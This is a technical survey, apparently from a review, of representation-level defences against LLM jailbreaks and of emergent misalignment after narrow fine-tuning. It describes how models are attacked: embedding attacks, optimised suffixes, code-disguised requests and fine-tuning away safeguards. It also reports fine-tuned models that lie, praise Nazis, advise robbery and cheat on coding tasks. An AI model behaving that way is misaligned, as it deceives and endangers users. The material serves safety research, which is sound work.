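Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, ran embedding attacks on the Llama 3 version with six settings and kept the most harmful answer to each request. A yes-or-no judge counted the attacks as successful on 90.2% of the 41 requests, but a judge that grades how harmful an answer is counted only 29.3%. The yes-or-no judge tends to judge an answer by its opening words, even when the rest is incoherent. Circuit breakers often seem to let a model start complying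 and then make the rest of the answer incoherent. This protects against misuse, but much less than the original figures suggested.

### Grouping harmful text and keeping harmless text away from it

Circuit breakers push harmful activations away from their original positions, but the loss has no term that keeps them apart from harmless activations. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) introduced a related method, RepBend, which also makes harmful activations more similar to one another. According to Simko and colleagues, RepBend's distance term can grow without limit, so the developer has to stop training at the right moment. The released Llama 3 version solved 49.1% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 75.4% for the original model. The Mistral version showed no such drop.

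Simko and colleagues replaced these terms with a triplet loss, a tool from image recognition that compares two distances. An example should be closer to one point than to another by at least a set margin $m$, and once it is, the loss is zero. They use one such loss for harmful text and one for harmless text:

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0,\ d(h'_{\text{harmful}}, c) - d(h'_{\text{harmful}}, h_{\text{harmful}}) + m\big)$$

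$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max\big(0,\ d(h'_{\text{harmless}}, h_{\text{harmless}}) - d(h'_{\text{harmless}}, c) + m\big)$$

Here $d$ is a distance and $c$ is the average of the new harmful activations in the batch. Training should move the activations for harmful text toward $c$ and away from their old positions, while keeping those for harmless text near their old positions and far from $c$. The table shows the calculation for invented distances and a margin of 3.

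| Activation | Distance that should be small | Distance that should be large | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, early in training | 4, to the harmful average | 2, to its old position | 4 − 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Harmful, later | 1, to the harmful average | 5, to its old position | 0 |
| Harmless, after drifting | 5, to its old position | 5, to the harmful average | 5 − 5 + 3 = 3 |
| Harmless, unmoved, far from harmful text | 0, to its old position | 10, to the harmful average | 0 |
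| Harmless, unmoved, close to harmful text | 0, to its old position | 1, to the harmful average | 0 − 1 + 3 = 2 |

This method differs most from circuit breakers in the last row. A harmless request that resembles harmful ones, such as a question about killing a computer process, has a positive loss even if its activation has not changed. The loss falls only when the two groups move apart. A third term penalises changes in the model's next-token probabilities on harmless text.

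#### Searching for hard harmful examples

A safety-trained model refuses most plain harmful requests, so its activations on them may be a poor guide to the states in which it complies. Simko and colleagues therefore add a search for harmful activations that are hard to tell from harmless ones. Every 30 training steps, the algorithm picks a random layer in roughly the first two thirds of the network and inserts a linear map that changes the activations there. It trains this map to make harmful answers likely, then keeps updating it as the model changes. About 30% of the harmful activations used in training come from the model with the map switched on. A single map has to work on all examples, whereas latent adversarial training (LAT) looks for a separate perturbation for each one.

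The next table gives attack success rates on Llama 3 8B. The suffix search is stronger than the usual version and covers 80 requests.

| Training | Suffix search, yes-or-no judge | Embedding attack, yes-or-no judge | Embedding attack, graded judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 100% | 90.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 13.8% | 90.2% | 29.3% |
| RepBend | 11.3% | 73.2% | 39.0% |
| Triplet loss | 0.0% | 65.9% | 12.2% |
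| Triplet loss with search | 3.8% | 75.6% | 4.9% |

The triplet loss clearly did better than circuit breakers against the suffix search, with 0 successful attacks in 80 compared with 11. By the graded judge, embedding attacks succeeded on 2 of 41 requests against the version that searches for hard examples and on 12 against circuit breakers, a difference that is also unlikely to be chance. But searching for hard examples only reduced the successes from 5 to 2, and by the yes-or-no judge it made the model slightly worse.

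The circuit breakers and RepBend models were the released versions, which were trained on different data, so the difference in loss may not explain the whole gap. Simko and colleagues trained a model on their own data with a loss close to that of circuit breakers. Embedding attacks on this model succeeded 22.0% of the time according to the graded judge, a rate between those for circuit breakers and the full triplet loss. They do not report results for the stronger suffix search on this model.

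On Mistral, the triplet loss's advantage over circuit breakers mostly disappears. Under the graded judge, embedding attacks succeeded on 34.1% of requests with the triplet loss and 41.5% with circuit breakers, a difference of three requests. Scores from the yes-or-no judge favoured circuit breakers. Both Llama 3 versions kept their general abilities, including mathematics. Simko and colleagues did not test harmless requests that look dangerous, where separating harmful from harmless representations ought to help most.

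### Tying harmfulness to refusal

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that harmfulness and refusal have distinct directions. If a model can recognise harm without refusing, making the two signals rise together might help. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the directions are most similar around layer 12 and diverge most between layers 20 and 28. In Qwen2.5 7B, their cosine similarity is only 0.05 to 0.17 through most of the network.

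In Llama, successful role-play prompts left the harm signal in place but suppressed the refusal signal. Automated rewriting suppressed the harm signal, and requests disguised as programming tasks suppressed both. Both signals were also measured while the model was writing its answer. At that stage, the harm signal appeared strongly under the first two attacks and weakly under the third. So the harm signal often appears while the model writes a harmful answer, even when the request itself did not trigger it.

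The rewriting attack is hard to reconcile with the theory. The model complied even though the refusal signal stayed active in the prompt, so an active refusal direction evidently does not guarantee a refusal.

#### The training objective

Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the activation at the last token of the request and the harmfulness direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the cosine between the activation at the last marker before the answer and the refusal direction. The losses for harmful and harmless prompts are

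$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, 0.5 - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, 0.5 - p_{\text{ref}})$$

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

If a disguised harmful request has a harm signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1, the loss is 0.4, all due to the weak refusal signal. A harmless request with signals of 0.2 and −0.1 has a loss of 0.2. Chua and colleagues apply the same losses to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the answer, using directions computed from answers. They train two to four layers at a time, choosing layers where the directions are most distinct (25 to 28 in Llama), and recompute the directions every 200 steps.

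The two halves of each loss are independent, so a weak refusal signal is penalised equally whether or not the model has recognised the harm. The two signals become coupled only because both have to be high on harmful examples and low on harmless ones. HARC's full objective also constrains the model's output by keeping next-token probabilities on harmless text close to the original model's and training the model to write explicit refusals.

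#### Results

Chua and colleagues tested HARC with four attacks, including automated rewriting, persuasive rewording and requests disguised as code. Their "success rate" is the judge's average score, rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1. A value of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the answers were fully harmful, or that every answer contained only the warnings or general information that earn a score of 2. The table also shows how many of the harmless XSTest requests each model refused.

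| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, attack score | Llama 3.1 8B, XSTest refused | Qwen2.5 7B, attack score | Qwen2.5 7B, XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.632 | 9.1% |
| Refusal training | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.257 | 33.9% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.067 | 48.8% | 0.324 | 16.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 0.509 | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | 0.019 | 100% |
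| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.133 | 2.6% |

HARC is the only method here that made both models much harder to attack without making them refuse more XSTest prompts. On Llama, it only slightly outperformed circuit breakers, which caused fewer refusals on a second set of harmless requests (5.4% versus 8.1%). On Qwen, circuit breakers hardly worked, even after Chua and colleagues trained for longer and tried other layers. They also had to rewrite RepBend's training code, and their judge counts off-topic or empty replies as refusals, so RepBend's 100% may partly reflect a broken model.

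HARC also worked on models about ten times as large. It lowered the attack score from 0.618 to 0.064 on Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 on Qwen2.5 72B. But both models refused more harmless requests. On the second set, refusals rose from 2.0% to 7.4% for Llama and from 2.7% to 14.8% for Qwen.

Requests disguised as code remained the most effective attack. HARC reduced their score only from 0.350 to 0.290 on Llama 8B, and the model still represented them much like harmless prompts. Chua and colleagues say that the loss has almost no gradient on such prompts, because their activations are nearly at right angles to both directions. This seems to be a mistake. If $c$ is the cosine between an activation $h$ and a direction, the gradient of $c$ with respect to $h$ has length

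$$\frac{\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

which is largest when $c = 0$, so for a given $\lVert h \rVert$ the loss would push hardest on exactly these prompts if it were applied to them. A likelier explanation is that the training set contained none of them, and that what the model learned from other harmful requests did not carry over to code.

Chua and colleagues did not test attackers who know how HARC works. An attacker with the weights can undo HARC by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples, compared with about 400 for circuit breakers. They attribute this to HARC changing only a small part of the activation space. Coupling harmfulness and refusal may also help an attacker who removes directions, because the two would then share one direction.

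### Which geometry is better?

Simko and colleagues want the representations of harmful text to be far from those of harmless text, whereas Chua and colleagues want harmfulness and refusal to go together. Either aim can succeed without the other. Suppose each prompt has a harm signal and a refusal signal, each 0 or 1, written as (harm, refusal). If harmful prompts have the values (1, 0) and harmless ones (0, 0), the two groups are perfectly separated, but the model recognises harm and still complies. If harmful prompts and harmless prompts that look dangerous both have the values (1, 1), the signals are perfectly coupled, but the groups are not separated and the model refuses both.

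A model meets both aims when harmful prompts are at (1, 1) and harmless ones at (0, 0), and HARC's losses train the model toward these positions. The triplet loss could do the same if its target were the average activation of refusals instead of the average activation of harmful text. Simko and colleagues suggest trying other targets, and Zou and colleagues had already proposed moving harmful activations toward a refusal direction.

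The evidence that extra separation helps is weak. Simko and colleagues trained a version without the loss term that keeps harmless text away from the harmful average. Embedding attacks succeeded on 3 of 41 requests without the term and 5 with it when scored by the graded judge, but succeeded less often with the term when scored by the yes-or-no judge. The term barely changed how well the method carried over to translated or randomly capitalised harmful text. Simko and colleagues conclude that the term is important, but these results don't show that.

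The closest comparison for HARC is a model with the same refusal training and the same penalty for changing on harmless text, but without the losses on the two directions. Adding those losses lowered the average score over three attacks from 0.233 to 0.120 on Llama and from 0.400 to 0.173 on Qwen, and also reduced XSTest refusals. So setting the geometry seems to help. But the losses combine both aims, and no version of the model was trained for only one, so the gain may not come from the coupling.

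An experiment that Zou and colleagues ran for another purpose offers better evidence for coupling. They left the original model unchanged, trained a probe to recognise harmful answers from its activations, and replaced the answer with a refusal as soon as the probe flagged a token. On Llama 3, this lowered the average attack success rate over five tests from 32.6% to 9.0% with a linear probe and 6.8% with a small neural network, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. All three defences refused ordinary requests equally often. The attackers did not know about the probe, so the comparison favours it. Still, the original activations separated harmful from harmless answers well enough to stop most of these attacks once detection triggered a refusal. Stopping requests disguised as code probably requires better separation first, because the model's activations barely reflect the harm in them.

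## Why might robustness and cleaner representations go together?

One possible explanation is superposition, in which a model represents features along overlapping directions. This overlap may let an attacker change one feature's value by altering others. If so, training against attacks should reduce the overlap, which would also make the remaining features easier to read. Researchers have tested this idea on toy networks and image classifiers, but hardly at all on language models.

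### How overlap helps an attacker

In the earlier example, the three arrows for toxicity, anger and slang are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. A network reads a feature by taking the dot product of its activations with that feature's arrow. If a remark has an anger value of 0.4 and no toxicity or slang, its toxicity reading is 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.2 instead of 0.

A remark with 0.4 of toxicity and nothing else gives a toxicity reading of 0.4. Adding 0.4 of anger lowers the reading to 0.2, and adding 0.4 of slang as well lowers it to zero. The remark is still just as toxic, but a safeguard that relies on this reading would miss it.

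Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading of feature $j$ as

$$v_j^{\top} h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j^{\top} v_i)$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $a_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present, and $v_i$ is its direction. The first term is the true value and the sum is interference. On ordinary inputs most features are absent, so the sum stays small, and a network can learn a threshold that ignores small readings. An attacker can instead change many features slightly, choosing each change so that its interference pushes the same way.

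Suppose 400 features each overlap with feature $j$ by only 0.05, and the attacker's total change can have a length of at most 0.5. The attacker can reach this limit by changing each feature by 0.025, since $0.025 \times \sqrt{400} = 0.5$. Each change moves the reading of feature $j$ by only 0.00125, but together they move it by $400 \times 0.025 \times 0.05 = 0.5$. A random change of the same length would typically move it by about 0.025, one-twentieth as much.

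The effect should grow as features become more crowded. If $N$ feature directions are spread evenly in $M$ dimensions, each feature's squared overlaps with all $N$ features, including itself, add up to $N/M$. An attack of length $r$ can then move a feature's reading by up to $r\sqrt{N/M}$. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the reading can move about 2.2 times as far as it could if no features overlapped.

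### Image models that people could interpret

Researchers had linked robustness to interpretability before anyone proposed superposition as the reason. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues plotted how strongly each pixel affected an image classifier's loss in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). The plots matched what people see in the images much better for adversarially trained classifiers than for ordinary ones. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues then found in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) that they could roughly recover an image from a robust model's representation of it, and could visualise and manipulate the model's features directly.

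Tsipras and colleagues proposed an explanation that does not involve superposition. They constructed data with one strong feature that indicates the right class 95% of the time and many weak ones. With 10,000 weak features, for example, each might average 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with random noise of standard deviation 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 gives the right class more than 99% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 toward the wrong class reverses the sign of that average, and accuracy drops below 1%.

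Tsipras and colleagues studied data with one strong feature, which predicts the label 95% of the time, and many weak ones. They proved that any classifier with 99% accuracy on this data has at most 19% accuracy under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack, because the attacker's shifts are too small to reverse that feature. Adversarial training therefore makes the classifier stop using the weak features. People also ignore tiny changes to pixels, so Tsipras and colleagues expected a model trained to ignore them to rely on features closer to the ones people use.

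This example also relies on many small pushes adding up, but the weakness comes from the data and doesn't require features to share dimensions. The existence of adversarial examples is therefore not evidence for superposition in particular.

The image results call for some caution because, as *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* notes, the claims about human alignment rest mostly on visualisations, without tests on human subjects. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) later strengthened the link somewhat in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* by training classifiers directly to have gradients that match human perception, which made the classifiers more robust. But *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that gradients match human perception best at an intermediate level of robustness and less well beyond it.

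Neurons that are easier to interpret do not prove that a network has less superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that rotating a set of perpendicular feature directions can make single neurons respond to several features, even though no two features overlap. Training that reversed such a rotation would make the neurons easier to interpret without changing the amount of superposition.

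### Testing cause and effect in toy networks

Researchers need to know all of a network's features to measure superposition exactly, so they build toy networks. Elhage and colleagues attacked toy networks by changing inputs by up to 10% of the average input length. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. They also briefly tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition. Eliminating superposition took attacks of 80% of the input length, which they considered unreasonably large. They were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

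Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested both directions of the relationship more thoroughly. They trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. In the first experiment, they trained 30 networks and varied how often each feature was present, from every input to one input in ten. Rarer features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

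The exception was a dip in vulnerability where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. These toy networks set negative readings to zero, so the negative reading that one feature causes in its opposite disappears. Vulnerability therefore depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

Changing how often features occur also changes the inputs used to measure vulnerability, so this experiment does not fully isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that rarer features should, if anything, make a network harder to attack, because fewer of its outputs respond to small changes. The second experiment avoids most of this problem by comparing ordinary and adversarially trained networks on the same kind of data. In adversarial training, half of the loss came from clean inputs and half from attacked ones. At a given feature frequency, the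 adversarially trained networks were more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair whose overlaps the researchers plotted, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network.

The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are harder to exploit than others. Adversarial training may also improve robustness in ways unrelated to superposition.

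#### From toy networks to an image classifier

Nobody can list the features of a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis measured feature overlap indirectly, using sparse autoencoders. These are small networks trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few directions at a time, chosen from a large learned set. Rebuilding should be harder when many features overlap. Gorton and Lewis compared four versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier. Other researchers had trained one version without attacks and the other three against attacks of different sizes. With the same number of directions, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust versions more accurately.

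Gorton and Lewis say they cannot think of a reason for this other than reduced superposition. Another possibility is that adversarial training makes the activations vary along fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the remaining features overlap just as much.

A strong attack also activated more features. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated an average of 126 of the autoencoder's features, and images altered by the strong attack activated 351. This fits the idea that an attack works by changing many features slightly at once. However, a weaker one-step attack activated only 128. The increase may also have another explanation, because an autoencoder may need more features to reconstruct any kind of activation that was not in its training data.

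In ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition. They could not reduce superposition directly to see whether the classifier became more robust, so the evidence that superposition causes vulnerability comes from the toy networks.

### Removing the compression

Stevinson and colleagues tested that causal claim more directly. Their toy network's task is to identify which of several classes has the most evidence in the input. All the information passes through a narrow layer whose width the researchers could set. They knew the correct answer for every possible input, so they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

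With fewer dimensions than classes, the directions for the classes have to overlap. The attack that best moves an input from class $s$ to class $t$ is then

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$$

where $W_e$ maps inputs to the narrow layer and $w_t$ and $w_s$ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. This formula says how much to change the evidence for every class, including those that seem to have nothing to do with the switch. When Stevinson and colleagues let a standard gradient search find attacks on its own, these had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the formula's prediction. Random directions had a similarity of about zero.

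As a control, they gave the layer as many dimensions as there were classes. The network then learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The next table shows how the share of inputs classified correctly under attack changed as they added classes without widening the layer.

| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
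|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

More classes also make the task harder, but that cannot explain the whole pattern. The network was right 87.2% of the time with ten classes in five dimensions but only 11.1% of the time with eight classes in two dimensions, so crowding matters in this setting.

Overlap may also explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. If two networks arrange their features in the same way, the formula gives the same attack for both. Stevinson and colleagues controlled how similar the arrangements were by changing which classes' evidence tended to appear together. When the classes were independent, networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks designed for one network worked on another. When strong correlations in the data led every network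 to nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks worked on another network.

#### Image classifiers with a narrow last layer

The researchers then inserted a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers, which are image classifiers built like language models. On a task with ten classes, they used the overlaps in this layer to predict how an attack would affect the classes not directly involved in it. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten.

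But widening the layer did little to protect these classifiers. Under attack, the version with two dimensions was right 11.5% of the time and the version with ten dimensions 13.8%. On clean images, their accuracies were 57.6% and 89.1%, so the attack reversed a larger share of the wider version's correct answers.

Stevinson and colleagues argue from these figures that low capacity alone does not explain vulnerability, because accuracy on blurred or noisy images did rise as the layer got wider. The figures also show that removing most of the overlap from one layer does not necessarily make a classifier safer. Features may still overlap in earlier layers, or the attacks may exploit something else. The researchers claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, and say that vulnerability can also arise without it.

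### Which features does adversarial training remove?

If adversarial training reduces superposition, a network must either store fewer features or arrange them better. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) examines which features disappear, using the same toy networks as Gorton and Lewis. It counts a feature as dropped if its direction has shrunk to almost zero length. Adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones at all four frequencies tested. The dropped features interfered more with the rest, and the remaining features tended to form pairs pointing in opposite directions.

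Elimadi chose the range containing the four frequencies because the difference appeared consistently there. Outside that range, both kinds of network dropped most features or kept nearly all of them. He also rescaled all the directions to the same length before comparing them, which makes the measurement of interference less reliable. Once a feature's direction has almost vanished, what remains may be weak evidence of how much the feature interfered before training removed it. Measuring interference first, and then training the same network against attacks, would give stronger evidence that interference determines which features training removes.

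In a second experiment, Elimadi made 30 strong features 30 times as large as the other 70. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features every time. The ordinary networks dropped none at two of the four frequencies. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by removing the features that are easy to disturb, which leaves fewer to store.

This conclusion resembles the one Tsipras and colleagues reached for image classifiers, but the experiment's design makes the result almost inevitable. When each feature is present in a tenth of the inputs, about three strong features are present at a time, each with a value near 5.7. The average input then has a length of nearly 10, and an attack can have a length of nearly 1. A weak feature has a value of only about 0.19 when present, so the attacker can easily erase or fake it. A network that has to reconstruct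 inputs accurately under such attacks therefore gains little from storing weak features. An experiment with a smaller difference in strength between the features would better show whether interference itself matters.

### Evidence that adversarial training can add features

The strongest evidence against a simple link comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They also used sparse autoencoders, but measured how evenly activity was spread over the features. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of all activity, the effective number of features is

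$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Four equally active features count as 4. If one accounts for 70% of the activity and the other three for 10% each, they count as about 2.6. Dividing this count, $F$, by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. In toy networks, where the researchers could check it, the measure correlated strongly with the true value ($r = 0.94$).

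They then trained image classifiers of various sizes against attacks. If superposition caused vulnerability in any simple way, the number of features should have fallen every time. Instead, the result depended on the task and the size of the network:

| Condition | Effect of adversarial training on the number of features |
|---|---|
| Two classes | Up to twice as many |
| Ten classes | Up to 60% fewer |
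| One-layer network with 8 units | Fewer at every level of difficulty |
| One-layer network with 512 units | More, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18, early layers | Up to 50% fewer |
| ResNet-18, late layers | Up to four times as many |

Harder tasks pushed the networks towards fewer features, while greater network size pushed them towards more. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding defensive features, while a network without it has to lose some features. The pattern has exceptions that they cannot explain. In some cases, mild adversarial training increased the number of features and stronger training reduced it below the starting level. Some networks also had fewer features on tasks with two classes than on tasks with three.

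The increase in the late layers of ResNet-18 may be compatible with what Gorton and Lewis found in the same type of network, although the two results seem to conflict. Gorton and Lewis used classifiers trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, while Bereska and colleagues used a data set with ten. If Bereska and colleagues' explanation is right, the harder task should push the same network towards fewer features. The two groups also measured different things, so settling this would require applying the same measure to both data sets.

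A higher feature count also doesn't always mean more overlap. A layer with 512 neurons could go from 100 effective features to 200 and still have enough dimensions to keep them all perpendicular. The changes in the table are relative to networks without adversarial training, so they don't show whether the features had begun to overlap. The results do rule out the claim that adversarial training always works by reducing the number of features. They are weaker evidence against the claim that overlap makes networks vulnerable, and Bereska and colleagues leave open whether it does.

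### More data and more attacks do different things

This account differs from the argument for including toxic text in pretraining, although both involve superposition and predict a cleaner concept of harm. Li and colleagues' argument depends on how common a concept is and doesn't involve attacks. If a network sees a concept more often, errors in representing it add more to the average loss, so training should give it a direction with less interference. Adversarial training doesn't change how often the concept appears, but it makes interference add more to the loss because the attacker looks for the inputs on which interference does the most damage.

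In Elimadi's second experiment, the weak features occurred exactly as often as the strong ones, but training against attacks removed only the weak ones. A concept can therefore be common in the training data and still be removed by this training if its signal is weak.

The two mechanisms should also affect the rest of the network differently. Extra data on toxicity should mainly affect toxicity, but it could crowd other features closer together, as when the toxicity arrow moved away from anger and slang in the earlier example. Training under attack should affect any feature that an attacker can exploit. It might even make a concept of harm cleaner but cruder. A coded insult may give a much fainter signal than an openly violent threat, and training might discard faint signals along with the interference. None of these experiments tested this on harmful text.

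Learning a cleaner concept from more data also does not by itself make a model robust. In Li and colleagues' experiment, without steering, optimised suffixes succeeded about equally often against the models pretrained with and without toxic text.

### How much of this applies to language models?

Language models almost certainly have overlapping features. Stevinson and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B has more than 128,000 possible output tokens but activations with only 4,096 dimensions, so the directions for those tokens cannot all be perpendicular. The frequency mechanism also has some support in language models. Merullo and colleagues found cleaner linear representations for facts that appeared more often in the training data, though this evidence is correlational.

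It is unknown whether attacks on language models exploit this overlap. Yu and colleagues showed that successful attacks weaken the refusal signal, but that could happen with or without interference from unrelated features. Overlap seems a more natural explanation for optimised suffixes than for persuasive rewordings. An optimised suffix looks as meaningless as the noisy patterns that fool image classifiers, and it might work by activating many features that each push slightly against refusal. A persuasive rewording changes what the request appears to mean, so it could succeed even if no features overlapped. Researchers could test the explanation for suffixes by measuring which features a successful suffix activates and how each overlaps with the refusal direction.

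There is also no direct evidence that adversarial training reduces superposition in language models. Abbas and colleagues measured how concentrated the refusal signal was in Llama 2, not how much it overlapped with other features. Bereska and colleagues applied their measure to one small language model, Pythia-70M, but did not train it against attacks. Their account doesn't clearly predict what such training would do. The great difficulty of predicting text should favour fewer features, but learning to refuse harmful requests is a narrow task for a large network, which should favour more.

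The training also differs in timing and length. Gorton and Lewis trained their toy networks against attacks from the beginning, for 150,000 steps. Developers usually apply adversarial training to a finished language model, often for only a few hundred steps. That may be enough to change how the model uses its existing features, but it leaves much less time for those features to rearrange.

The most direct test would be to reduce the overlap in a language model and see whether it becomes harder to attack. Reducing the overlap may already be feasible. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) describes fine-tuning language models so that their activations are combinations of a few nearly perpendicular features, without losing performance on the fine-tuning task. It leaves the question of whether such models resist attacks better for later work.

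## When does training on harmful answers make a model worse?

Unlike circuit-breaker training, ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers makes a model more likely to write them. Pretraining on an abusive forum also makes harmful text more probable, but mainly as a continuation of similar text. The rest of the corpus also contains text by many other kinds of writers. In fine-tuning, the harmful text is the assistant's answer, so the update changes how the assistant behaves.

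A model trained on harmful answers may stop refusing harmful requests, or it may start to misbehave in ways that never appeared in its training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats these as related but distinct failures.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered the second failure in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python. Each answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. In a follow-up, *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report that it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

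Two control data sets used similar requests. One had answers with secure code, and the other had the same insecure code but with users asking for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither produced broad misbehaviour in the original tests. The researchers proposed that insecure code implies a malicious author when nobody asked for it, but not when it is part of a lesson.

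Dubiński and colleagues later found that the second control had partly hidden the problem. They trained GPT-4.1, a newer model, on the classroom version, and almost none of its answers to the usual test questions, such as how to make money quickly, were misaligned. When they worded the questions to resemble the classroom requests, an average of 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. In GPT-4o, the reworded questions produced a rate of only 0.3%.

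The frequency of misaligned answers varies widely with the model and the data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a rise from 0% to 40.7% in Llama 3.3 70B after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which the rate also shifted substantially when researchers rescored the same answers with a different judge or threshold.

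#### Other data and other kinds of training

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on any of the sets of wrong answers, but not after training on correct ones. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, perhaps because models trained on absurd advice gave more answers that the judge set aside as satire.

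Losing safety training cannot fully explain why the fine-tuning made the model broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse. Before the fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas. Afterwards, it was about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version was after the same fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for incorrect answers. The model became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example. In its reasoning, it sometimes described itself as a "bad boy" or another character.

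Training on harmless answers can also make a model worse. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that training on answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, produced emergent misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not. Some realistic data did less damage than the synthetic sets. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding tasks, the models became more deceptive but not broadly misaligned.

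### A persona in the activations

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of the misalignment with a sparse autoencoder that had learned 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's activations. They picked the 1,000 features that became most active after training on bad advice, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled it best. The most effective one represented a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

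They concluded that pretraining gives a model representations of many characters, and that narrow fine-tuning can strengthen a bad one. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found many stories about villains and domination. This suggests that the personas come from such stories, but only pretraining a model without those stories could show whether it would resist emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues found that adding stories about well-behaved AI to pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment, which gives little reason for optimism.

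*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a stronger causal test. It identifies a small set of directions that four unrelated kinds of bad data had in common and that were already present before fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, but removing them from the weight updates left the rate at 26.6%. Adding the directions to a model that had not been trained on the bad data raised its rate to as much as 45.4%.

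None of this fully explains why a model learns the broad trait when the narrow one would fit the data. Soligo and colleagues propose that general misalignment needs smaller weight changes and is a more stable solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning schedules to find a solution that fitted the data equally well with less broad misalignment, but found no strong example.

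### Inoculation prompting

If the model learns a bad persona because nothing else explains the harmful answers, a developer can supply another explanation. Tan and colleagues put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example, left the harmful answers unchanged, and removed the instruction after training. They call this inoculation prompting. Wichers and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same method in *Inoculation Prompting*.

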